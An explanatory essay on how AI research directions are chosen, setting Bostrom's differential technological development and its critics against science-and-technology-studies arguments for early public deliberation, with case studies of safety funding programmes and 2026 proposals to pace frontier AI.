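# Differential technological development and public deliberation as ways of choosing AI research directions

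## Why the early choice of research direction matters, and two views of who should make it

Differential technological development and public deliberation are two ways of choosing which research to pursue before its results exist. Differential technological development means trying to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, so that protection arrives before danger. The idea comes from philosophers who study catastrophic risk. In public deliberation, ordinary people hear evidence, question experts, discuss the choice or part of it, and then give a judgement. The case for deliberating early, while the aims of research are still open, comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another.

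A research direction is a line of work that funders, laboratories or governments choose over others before its products exist. One current example is automating AI research, which means building AI systems that do the work of the people who build them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing such research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask for a halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Other choices get less attention. A science funder with a fixed budget can pay for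 narrow tools, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, or for general agents that carry out long tasks in any field. A laboratory has to divide its computing power between capabilities research, which makes systems more able, and work that makes them safer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how technologies fall into lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Lock-in often has less to do with technical superiority than with sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with everyone else who made the same choice. The paper argues that early technical and governance decisions in AI leave "foundational imprints" on how later models behave and how companies deploy them. For example, a laboratory that has spent years hiring people to build agents, and buying chips to run them, will find it expensive to change direction.

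### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British STS scholar, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and quotes Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

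Collingridge's illustration was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but they had no way of anticipating air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now anyone can list the harms, and altering the car is very difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning as an explicit argument:

- One can try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
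- Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable.
- Late control fails because the technology has become rigid.
- So the attempt at control fails either way.

Early choices matter because technologies become harder to change as they develop. This rigidity is partly technical, since developed technologies depend on one another and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed such risks since the 1970s, also describes a political cause, which is that technologies gain constituencies with an interest in keeping them as they are. But anyone who acts before this happens must do so with little evidence of the technology's effects. This has already been a problem with AI. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), generative AI spread faster than policy could follow, and many of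 its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

Collingridge thought society could still respond to the dilemma by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo the damage at little expense. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society never depends on one. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with these remedies. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is arguably such a remedy, since its signatories want the option of buying time, whether or not anyone uses it.

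Croy raises a good objection to this advice: being able to correct mistakes costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution from cars, it was equally impossible to work out what monitoring for it would cost or whether the expense would be worthwhile. Someone who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to prefer the correctable path and might as well choose at random. Croy answers that, for most technologies, we are never that ignorant. Some effects are easier to predict than others (those of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908), and a sensible strategy depends on how much we can predict. With very little knowledge, we should back a varied set of directions and make sure that some of them are correctable. As knowledge grows, we should give more weight to arguments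 for particular directions. If Croy is right, the best way to choose AI research directions depends heavily on how well anyone can foresee where each one leads.

The historical record also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, and one group of its cases concerns research rather than finished products. Some experts feared that early recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, later work on making lethal flu viruses transmissible between mammals, and new particle colliders might each set off a catastrophe. In all three cases, very little was known about the risks, but control over the research was unusually strong because research depends on public funding and review, governments or scientists can impose a moratorium, and the researchers form small, closely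 connected networks. The article acknowledges that the good outcomes with recombinant DNA and the colliders might reflect either sound management or luck.

Control over AI may not be as strong as it was over recombinant DNA. The article itself counts AI among the technologies that are hard to manage, because the name covers many different activities and a rule for all of them would restrict some of the wrong ones. Much of the disputed research also takes place inside companies, where a public funder's refusal has less effect than it did with recombinant DNA. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. AI research may still be easier to redirect now than later, but this doesn't settle who could redirect it.

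### Two traditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002, in work on risks that threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and organisations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, later took up the idea. People in this tradition worry about mistakes that Collingridge's advice cannot handle, because an error can be corrected only if somebody is left to correct it. If one technology could cause an irreversible disaster and another could prevent it, the order in which they arrive may matter more than anything society learns afterwards, so it makes sense to try to influence that order even when the forecast is uncertain. Because the forecasting is technical, the choice in this tradition tends to fall to people who study the risks.

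STS scholars point out that research priorities already contain somebody's idea of what society needs. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, give the example of a US National Science Foundation report on combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science, which included "brain-to-brain interaction" among the hoped-for results. They ask who decided that this was a goal, on what authority, and whether it was the best use of public money when more than a billion people lacked safe water. Forecasting risk can't answer such questions, because a technology might be perfectly safe and still be a poor choice for a generation of researchers to work on. STS scholars see no reason why scientists alone should make that choice.

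### From the deficit model to upstream engagement

The STS position took its present form in Britain, out of two public quarrels. In 1985 a report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, described promoting public understanding of science as part of scientists' professional duty. The many programmes that followed were based on what critics came to call the deficit model, the belief that people distrust science because they are ignorant of it and that teaching them the facts will restore their trust. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, was the model's most prominent critic. According to *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an account of the British experience, Wynne complained that the model disregarded the expertise of people outside science. He also complained that it overlooked the possibility that public worries were about the institutions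 in charge of a technology and had little to do with technical matters.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") made that possibility hard to ignore. Ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, and then in 1996 announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. People who trusted official advice less after that did not do so because they lacked facts. Genetically modified (GM) crops caused a second dispute in the same decade. Wilsdon and Willis cite research at Lancaster which found that policy-makers tended to ask only what the risks were. Members of the public also asked questions that more lessons in genetics would not have answered: what effects nobody had anticipated, who would take responsibility for dealing with them, and whether those people deserved trust.

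In 2000 a report by a House of Lords committee, with Wynne as a key expert witness, described a crisis of trust and called for dialogue with the public. In *STS and democracy co-produced?*, Pallett and Chilvers quote its demand that dialogue stop being "an optional add-on" to policy-making. When the House of Lords (2001) debated the report, Lord Jenkin of Roding remarked that it had been received unusually warmly, including by the government.

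The word "crisis" needs some care. *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a commentary on a later Demos report, cites a poll in which 86 per cent of people in Britain said that science makes a good contribution to society, five points more than before. This is compatible with Wynne's diagnosis, since people can admire science and still doubt a ministry's use of it. The BSE and GM disputes were not a controlled test of the deficit model, but they showed that ignorance could not fully explain distrust, which was enough to discredit a policy that assumed it did.

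Dialogue could also come too late, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate on GM crops, called GM Nation?, but never made clear how it would use the results. Wilsdon and Willis thought its timing was perhaps its biggest flaw, because companies and other institutions had already made their commitments and the debate could no longer influence the direction of GM research. They called for public engagement to move "upstream", to a stage when people could still ask why a technology was needed, who would own it and who would benefit. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed to offer that opportunity, because they judged it to be roughly where biotechnology had been in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

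The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report with the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a similar call shortly before the pamphlet. It recommended starting a public debate on nanotechnologies immediately, "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". The government had commissioned the report partly because it feared a public backlash like the one against GM food. The working group included a social scientist, an environmentalist and a consumer advocate as well as scientists and engineers, and it gathered lay opinion through a survey and two workshops. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, explain that the academies thought it was early enough for such a debate because many of the big funding decisions had yet to be made, the more radical effects were still hypothetical, and the British media had barely covered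 the subject.

Ministers agreed, but for somewhat different reasons. The government's ten-year science strategy promised upstream debate partly so that public scepticism would not hold back technologies that were ready for use. That is a reason to consult people after the decision has been made. Wilsdon and Willis wanted engagement to shape the decisions themselves, and they criticised even the nanotechnology report for treating the public as one input to a process that others had designed. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people involved in the nanotechnology debate and found wide support for the inquiry but no agreement on what "upstream" meant. They warned that officials might replace a supposed deficit of public understanding with a supposed deficit of public engagement.

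### Four questions about who chooses

Bostrom's followers and the STS scholars both think that people can steer technology, and want to act early, before commitments become hard to change. They disagree about who should steer and by what criteria.

The recombinant DNA episode shows how far apart the two views can be even when their accounts hardly differ on the facts. In 1973 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on the risks of the new experiments. It called for a voluntary moratorium on certain kinds of research until scientists knew more. Judged by the absence of a catastrophe, this may be a model of early restraint, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists it, with reservations, among the successes. Wilsdon and Willis, drawing on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, note that the committee's eleven members were all men who were already doing such experiments. They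 also object that early exercises of this sort dealt mainly with risk and left out who would own and control the technology and what it was for.

"Who chooses?" is too coarse a question to sort this out, and it helps to break it into four:

- Who lists the options?
- Who sets the criteria for judging them?
- Who ranks the options by those criteria?
- Whose decision binds?

In 1973 a small group of scientists listed the options, chose hazard as the criterion and ranked them. Their moratorium was voluntary, so it bound only the researchers who chose to observe it. At Britain's first consensus conference on plant biotechnology, in 1994, a panel of ordinary citizens did the judging instead. They questioned expert witnesses over three days and reached their own conclusions, but there was no mechanism for turning those conclusions into policy, and one commentator said the event took place in "a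 political cul-de-sac".

Even people who are free to rank options as they like can rank only those on the list, which someone else may have written. In a 2008 British dialogue on nanomedicine, for example, members of the public weighed options drawn from a consultation with academics, clinicians and industry. Wilsdon and Willis report a warning from Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, that the choice of participants, questions and background information can bias the result of any such exercise, whether or not the organisers intend it. The same worry applies to expert committees. The fourfold division is only a convenience for comparing procedures. In practice the answers overlap, since an organisation that pays for research can often decide both which options are listed and which one is chosen.

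## How differential technological development picks what to speed up and slow down

Bostrom (2002) introduced differential technological development in five paragraphs near the end of *Existential Risks*, a long survey of dangers to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

### Bostrom's argument from the limits of bans

Bostrom thought that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. He was assuming a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. A ban that some people break is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But if the technology is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could wipe out humanity. People can still change how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in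 what order, so Bostrom recommended concentrating on that.

For nanotechnology, differential technological development meant deploying defences before many independent powers could build weapons. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom added in passing that our power over all this depends "on how we define 'we'". His paper never defines the word, but some of its advice suggests a definition. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, but welcomed them if "countries we identify as responsible" made them, because they would extend those countries' lead over potential enemies. Just before this, he argued that a coalition of states might have to restrict advanced nanotechnology for a time and, as a last resort, use force against a state that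 refused. He wanted the public to know about these risks and debate countermeasures, but in his discussion of pre-emptive action, the public matters mainly because democracies find it hard to act without its support.

Two of the technologies Bostrom wanted to promote now look like surprising choices. One was superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom accepted that it was dangerous but thought we would have to face that danger eventually. He argued that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous self-copying robots and an adequate defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do almost nothing to make superintelligence safer.

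The other was surveillance, which would make regulation easier to enforce. A footnote acknowledges that dictators could abuse it and recommends "two-way transparency", in which citizens can also watch the surveillance agencies.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, a line-by-line commentary on Bostrom's passage, Nielsen (2024) doubts both judgements. Getting superintelligence early makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he expects surveillance, by default, to increase risk. He also wonders whether people's lists of protective technologies simply reflect whichever danger is in the news, since in 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 the reverse was true. Still, he finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to build its defences.

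### Do dangerous technologies arrive anyway?

Bostrom later generalized this pessimism about bans in the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns the very long run and leaves the timing open, so differential technological development focuses on the order in which technologies arrive.

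Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates the conjecture with old ideas that came true. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. This is weak evidence, because such a list leaves out ideas that nobody ever built. Sandberg's survey of bans is more useful. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because software crosses borders easily, and decades of drug prohibition have not stopped criminals from inventing new drugs. Bans have worked better where a technology needs large, visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, or where hardly anyone wants it, as with human reproductive cloning. A single point of decision and enforcement also helps. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. But Sandberg finds that none of the bans worked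 completely.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks are worth having though they won't stop a determined burglar. Even without an outright ban, opposition to nuclear power has plausibly stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on what the public will tolerate. This is a fair correction to Bostrom's first step, but it does little to weaken the method, because a ban that some people evade still delays the technology.

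### Preferred orders and coupled technologies

Bostrom complicated his 2002 advice in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, such as having no defence against asteroids, and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the first creation of superintelligence, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which is a reason to develop it sooner, but a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control it.

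Bostrom also warns in the chapter about technology couplings, where developing one technology tends to bring about another. Someone who funds the first therefore has to count the second among its effects. His main example was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. Some people hoped this would be a safer route to machine intelligence than writing an AI from scratch, but the research might first teach engineers enough about the brain to build crude AI on similar principles, which Bostrom considered possibly the most dangerous kind.

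### How much the order matters: an illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 20. If the hazard of disaster between the two is 2 per cent a year, the chance of disaster during that gap is 1 − exp(−0.02 × gap in years).

| What happens | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
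| Nobody intervenes | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18.1% |
| A funder brings the defence forward 4 years | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 years | 11.3% |
| Regulators delay the danger 4 years | Year 14 | Year 20 | 6 years | 11.3% |
| Work on the defence also brings the danger forward 5 years | Year 5 | Year 16 | 11 years | 19.7% |

The risk depends only on the gap between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the defence, so delaying the danger by four years does as much good as speeding up the defence by four. Speeding up both equally changes nothing, which is Bostrom's neutral case. In the last row, the two are coupled, so the funder delivers the defence four years early but also brings the danger forward by more than four years, which leaves the world slightly worse off. The example assumes a perfect defence, which is optimistic. A defence that removed only half the hazard would leave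 a further 9.5 per cent chance of disaster in every decade that followed.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a realistic case of this kind. A philanthropist pays to make scientific institutions more effective, which speeds up science in every field. One of the discoveries this brings forward lets people engineer much deadlier viruses before anyone has the means (perhaps from AI) to defend against them.

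How bad that would be depends on the hazard, and forecasters disagree widely about how large the hazard is. Clancy drew on a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, debated long-run risks. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. Someone who accepted the 2 per cent in the table would put the risk of the ten-year gap at 18.1 per cent, while someone whose figure was 140 times lower would put it at about 0.14 per cent. They would still agree that a shorter gap is safer, but not on how much medical progress or economic growth to give up to shorten it.

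Clancy also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who objected in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep military science separate from the rest succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. Taking five years off the gap in the table would cut the risk from 18.1 to 9.5 per cent, which supports his reply.

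### What counts as protection, and when reordering works

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn Bostrom's few paragraphs into something that governments and research funders could use. Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg were the other authors. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts protective technologies by how they reduce a risk:

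- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does when fitted to a coal-fired power station.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine against an engineered virus would be one.
- **Substitute technologies** offer similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can deliberately change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a ninth of its starting level, so early buyers and subsidies made the technology cheaper for later buyers. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also sped up the technologies they developed, probably by a decade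 or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race.

According to Sandberg, reordering works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, when researchers can improve something that already exists, and when the result spreads easily and is itself safe. New encryption designed to resist quantum computers meets most of these conditions. A mature quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, but the problem is foreseeable and engineers are already building replacements. People also have to use the protection once they have it. In the 1960s the United States required electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, but military resentment delayed them for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

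Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. The technologies Bostrom most wanted to promote in 2002 were superintelligence, information technology and surveillance, which are all general-purpose. AI as a whole is too, although a particular method for making AI systems safe may be much easier to judge.

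Sandbrink and colleagues came to claim less for the approach. The first version of their paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), was subtitled "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". Responsible innovation is a policy approach in which researchers anticipate effects, reflect on their aims, include the public and respond to what they hear. By December 2023 they were calling the idea "an innovation governance consideration", and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped Bostrom's term for it.

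In the 2023 revision, differential technological development is only "one lens" for generating options, which "can then undergo more holistic consideration" under broader governance. The public could help choose at that later stage, but the abstract names only governments, philanthropic funders and companies as possible users. If citizens joined then, they would be weighing a list that people concerned with risk had already drawn up.

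### Why speeding up is easier than slowing down

Hurrying the defence is usually much easier in practice than delaying the danger, although the two were equally good in the table. The reason is a problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone, such as releasing a new organism into the environment. The actors may all mean well and share the same values, but they judge the action separately and sometimes get it wrong.

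Suppose 20 laboratories are each considering an experiment that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead. If they make their decisions independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If the laboratories pooled their evidence, they would probably make fewer mistakes. Competition could make things worse, since a laboratory that sees a rival going ahead has less reason to wait.

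The same arithmetic helps a good defence. If 20 funders each have only a 5 per cent chance of recognising its value, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will fund it, which is enough for the work to go ahead. Sandberg adds a political reason to prefer speeding up, which is that researchers resist any threat to their funding but welcome new money. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a later approach, "def/acc", first set out by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, as a version of Bostrom's idea that puts more weight on accelerating defence than on slowing offence.

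Delaying a dangerous technology may be difficult unless "a single or a handful of coordinating actors" lead it, according to a passage from Sandbrink and colleagues quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*. The most advanced AI may meet that condition for now, because training it costs so much. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, relies on this. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still build other AI, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage systems that help with forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Such control may not last long. Nielsen observes that small teams can often outperform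 a leading AI system a few years after a huge team built it.

The blessing also depends on the technology actually being protective. If just one of 20 funders mistakes a dangerous technology for a protective one, the freedom to act alone becomes the curse again.

### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Everything therefore depends on sorting technologies correctly, and this is the weakest step in the method. Nielsen collects cases in which well-informed people disagree:

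- **Missile shields.** Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" system would have protected the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts thought it would make war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to strike first, and its enemy may do something rash before the shield is ready.
- **Brain-computer interfaces.** These might help people keep up with much more intelligent machines. They might also give companies or governments a way to influence what people think.
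- **Geoengineering.** Deliberately altering the climate could limit global warming. It could also disrupt the Indian monsoon, and with it the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

Nielsen has often heard people dismiss the ambiguity in such cases, with some calling brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others calling them obviously offensive. He worries that funders are already spending money based on such judgements, and he notes that a preference for solving technology's problems with more technology shifts power towards technocrats.

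Sandberg concedes that people have often misjudged what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. But Sandberg argues that frequent failure doesn't make prediction hopeless. It's fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new long-lived environmental poison is bad. Prediction is also easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. And when a technology improves in small steps, people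 can extrapolate from what it already does, which is how they could foresee that better language models would produce better scams.

Nielsen and Sandberg disagree less than they first appear to. Nielsen agrees that it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology, such as flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft, raises or lowers risk. But he objects that Bostrom introduced differential technological development to guide long-term bets on new technologies, whose effect on risk is much less clear. Sandberg's clear cases help with those bets only when the new technology resembles one of them. Sandberg also suggests that people disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall. That seems right for seat belts, but the dispute over missile shields was about what would make people safer.

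Narrower categories remove some of the ambiguity. Nielsen criticises Bostrom's advice to avoid forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, but someone who wants governments to study geoengineering could easily agree with that advice. Nielsen himself says that the effects of brain-computer interfaces will depend on choices such as who owns them and how secure they are. Labelling a particular design makes more sense than labelling a whole field, but a funder choosing a research direction has to decide before the designs exist, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

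Forethought's proposal faces the same difficulty with AI. Its note acknowledges that outsiders might give a permitted model a prohibited capability with some further training. A system good at forecasting or policy analysis might also be useful for planning AI research, so a single model could have both capabilities to encourage and capabilities to restrict.

Nielsen wants people to re-evaluate regularly whether a line of work reduces risk, using independent judgements from diverse sources. Sandberg also values diverse evaluators, but for a different reason: they give a good defence more chances of finding a backer. A single funder acting on its own conviction can pay for a protective technology but can't provide an independent check on whether it works.

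## How the AI safety community chooses research directions, and the case for and against leaving it to experts

The AI safety community usually chooses research in three steps. Researchers write an agenda of problems they think matter, a funder turns part of it into a call for proposals, and reviewers pick the applications to support. Applicants write proposals to fit the call, so the people who draft the agenda and the call have a good deal of influence before anyone reads a proposal.

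### From agenda to grant

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, ran an early example in 2015. After a conference in Puerto Rico that January, it published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The agenda covered topics from law and economics to methods for proving that software does what its designers specified and for keeping control of a running system. Elon Musk promised $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and expert reviewers chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, some of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre under Bostrom. Thousands of people signed an open letter endorsing the agenda, but their signatures did not change its contents.

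The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) did a similar job for a much larger field. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including academics, company researchers and officials from both the United States and China. The document sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and identifies work that rivals could safely share because all would benefit. It came with no grant money. The range of countries was unusual, but the participants were there as specialists.

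In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a placement there by the training programme MATS, suggests how staff write such calls for proposals. A trainee might review the literature at length, collect views from many outside people and draft a section under a mentor's guidance. Trainees also interview outside experts and assess possible projects by how much the problem matters (importance), how few people work on it (neglectedness) and how far more effort would help (tractability). Part of the work is persuading researchers to take up neglected problems. Another foundation, Schmidt Sciences, offered grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other reaching above $5 million, according to *Request for Proposal, Science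 of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* listed an advisory board with two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, averaging roughly £450,000 each. The government's official call, *The Alignment Project*, lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, so companies that build or sell advanced AI are helping to pay for the research meant to make it safe.

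None of these programmes appears to have given lay people a part in drafting the list or choosing from it. British ministers answer to Parliament for the publicly funded share of the Alignment Project, but voters can object to a choice only after officials have made it. Otherwise, the same fairly small circle of researchers and funders lists the options, sets the criteria and ranks the applications. The funder's decision is binding only for its own money, and no outside reviewer allocates what the leading companies spend on capabilities.

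### Whether safety work speeds up capabilities

Experts who agree that safety research should go faster still disagree about which research counts as safety research. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the system to give answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the technique, and in 2022 it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Critics inside the community think it sped up commercial AI by making the models much more useful. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, has argued that its effect on the overall pace was small and that researchers needed to solve the simple problem before studying harder ones. Both positions rely on guesses about what would have happened without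 the technique.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave many models an overall capability score and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of these tests, so a rising safety score could reflect ordinary progress in capabilities. The correlation doesn't prove that safety research causes that progress, but it does mean that a funder who judges projects by such tests could pay for capabilities research without noticing.

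The newest evidence concerns AI that helps build AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluator METR published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A model that can do research may also help with safety, but a company has to decide where to use it.

Anthropic's strategy has the same difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy its safety practices. He says this works best for the company in front, and concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would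 have developed without Anthropic.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that speeding up all technological progress is protective, because it brings distant technologies forward by more years than near ones. In the earlier invented example, doubling the speed of all research would halve the ten-year gap between danger and defence, cutting the risk from 18.1 to 9.5 per cent.

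This depends on the defence speeding up as much as the danger. Suppose AI brings the danger forward from year 10 to year 5, but brings the defence forward only from year 20 to year 18, because people still have to test and install it. The gap is then 13 years and the risk about 22.9 per cent. Much the same worry motivated *Pacing the Frontier*.

### From speeding up safety to slowing the frontier

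The calls for proposals are meant to speed up safety work. In 2026 some of the people building the most advanced systems began to argue for slowing down as well, which is the other half of differential technological development. Nolan reports that the signatories of the July statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their request did not specify who would decide when to slow down.

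Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. Later that month the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises. It would divide the decisions roughly as follows:

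| Principle | What it would require | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | The company, which would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators |
| Testing | Mandatory tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other security risks | Government agencies or organisations they license; the government could block training or release |
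| Embedded evaluators | Access to safety practices much like an employee's | Outside evaluators |
| Speed limit | Possibly a wait before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Lawmakers would set the rule |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Lawmakers would set the rule |

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The same day, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each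 threshold.

The public would influence AI policy through elections. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Stanton that voters had shown in the midterms that they were unhappy about AI, and she expects the incoming Democratic Congress to regulate more actively. An election result can push politicians to act, but they can't learn from it whether a waiting period should last 14 days or 90.

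Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that slowing down can improve security. The 14-day wait is also a reason to be cautious about relying on expert judgement inside companies, because even a chief executive who thinks a longer wait is right may not feel free to impose it.

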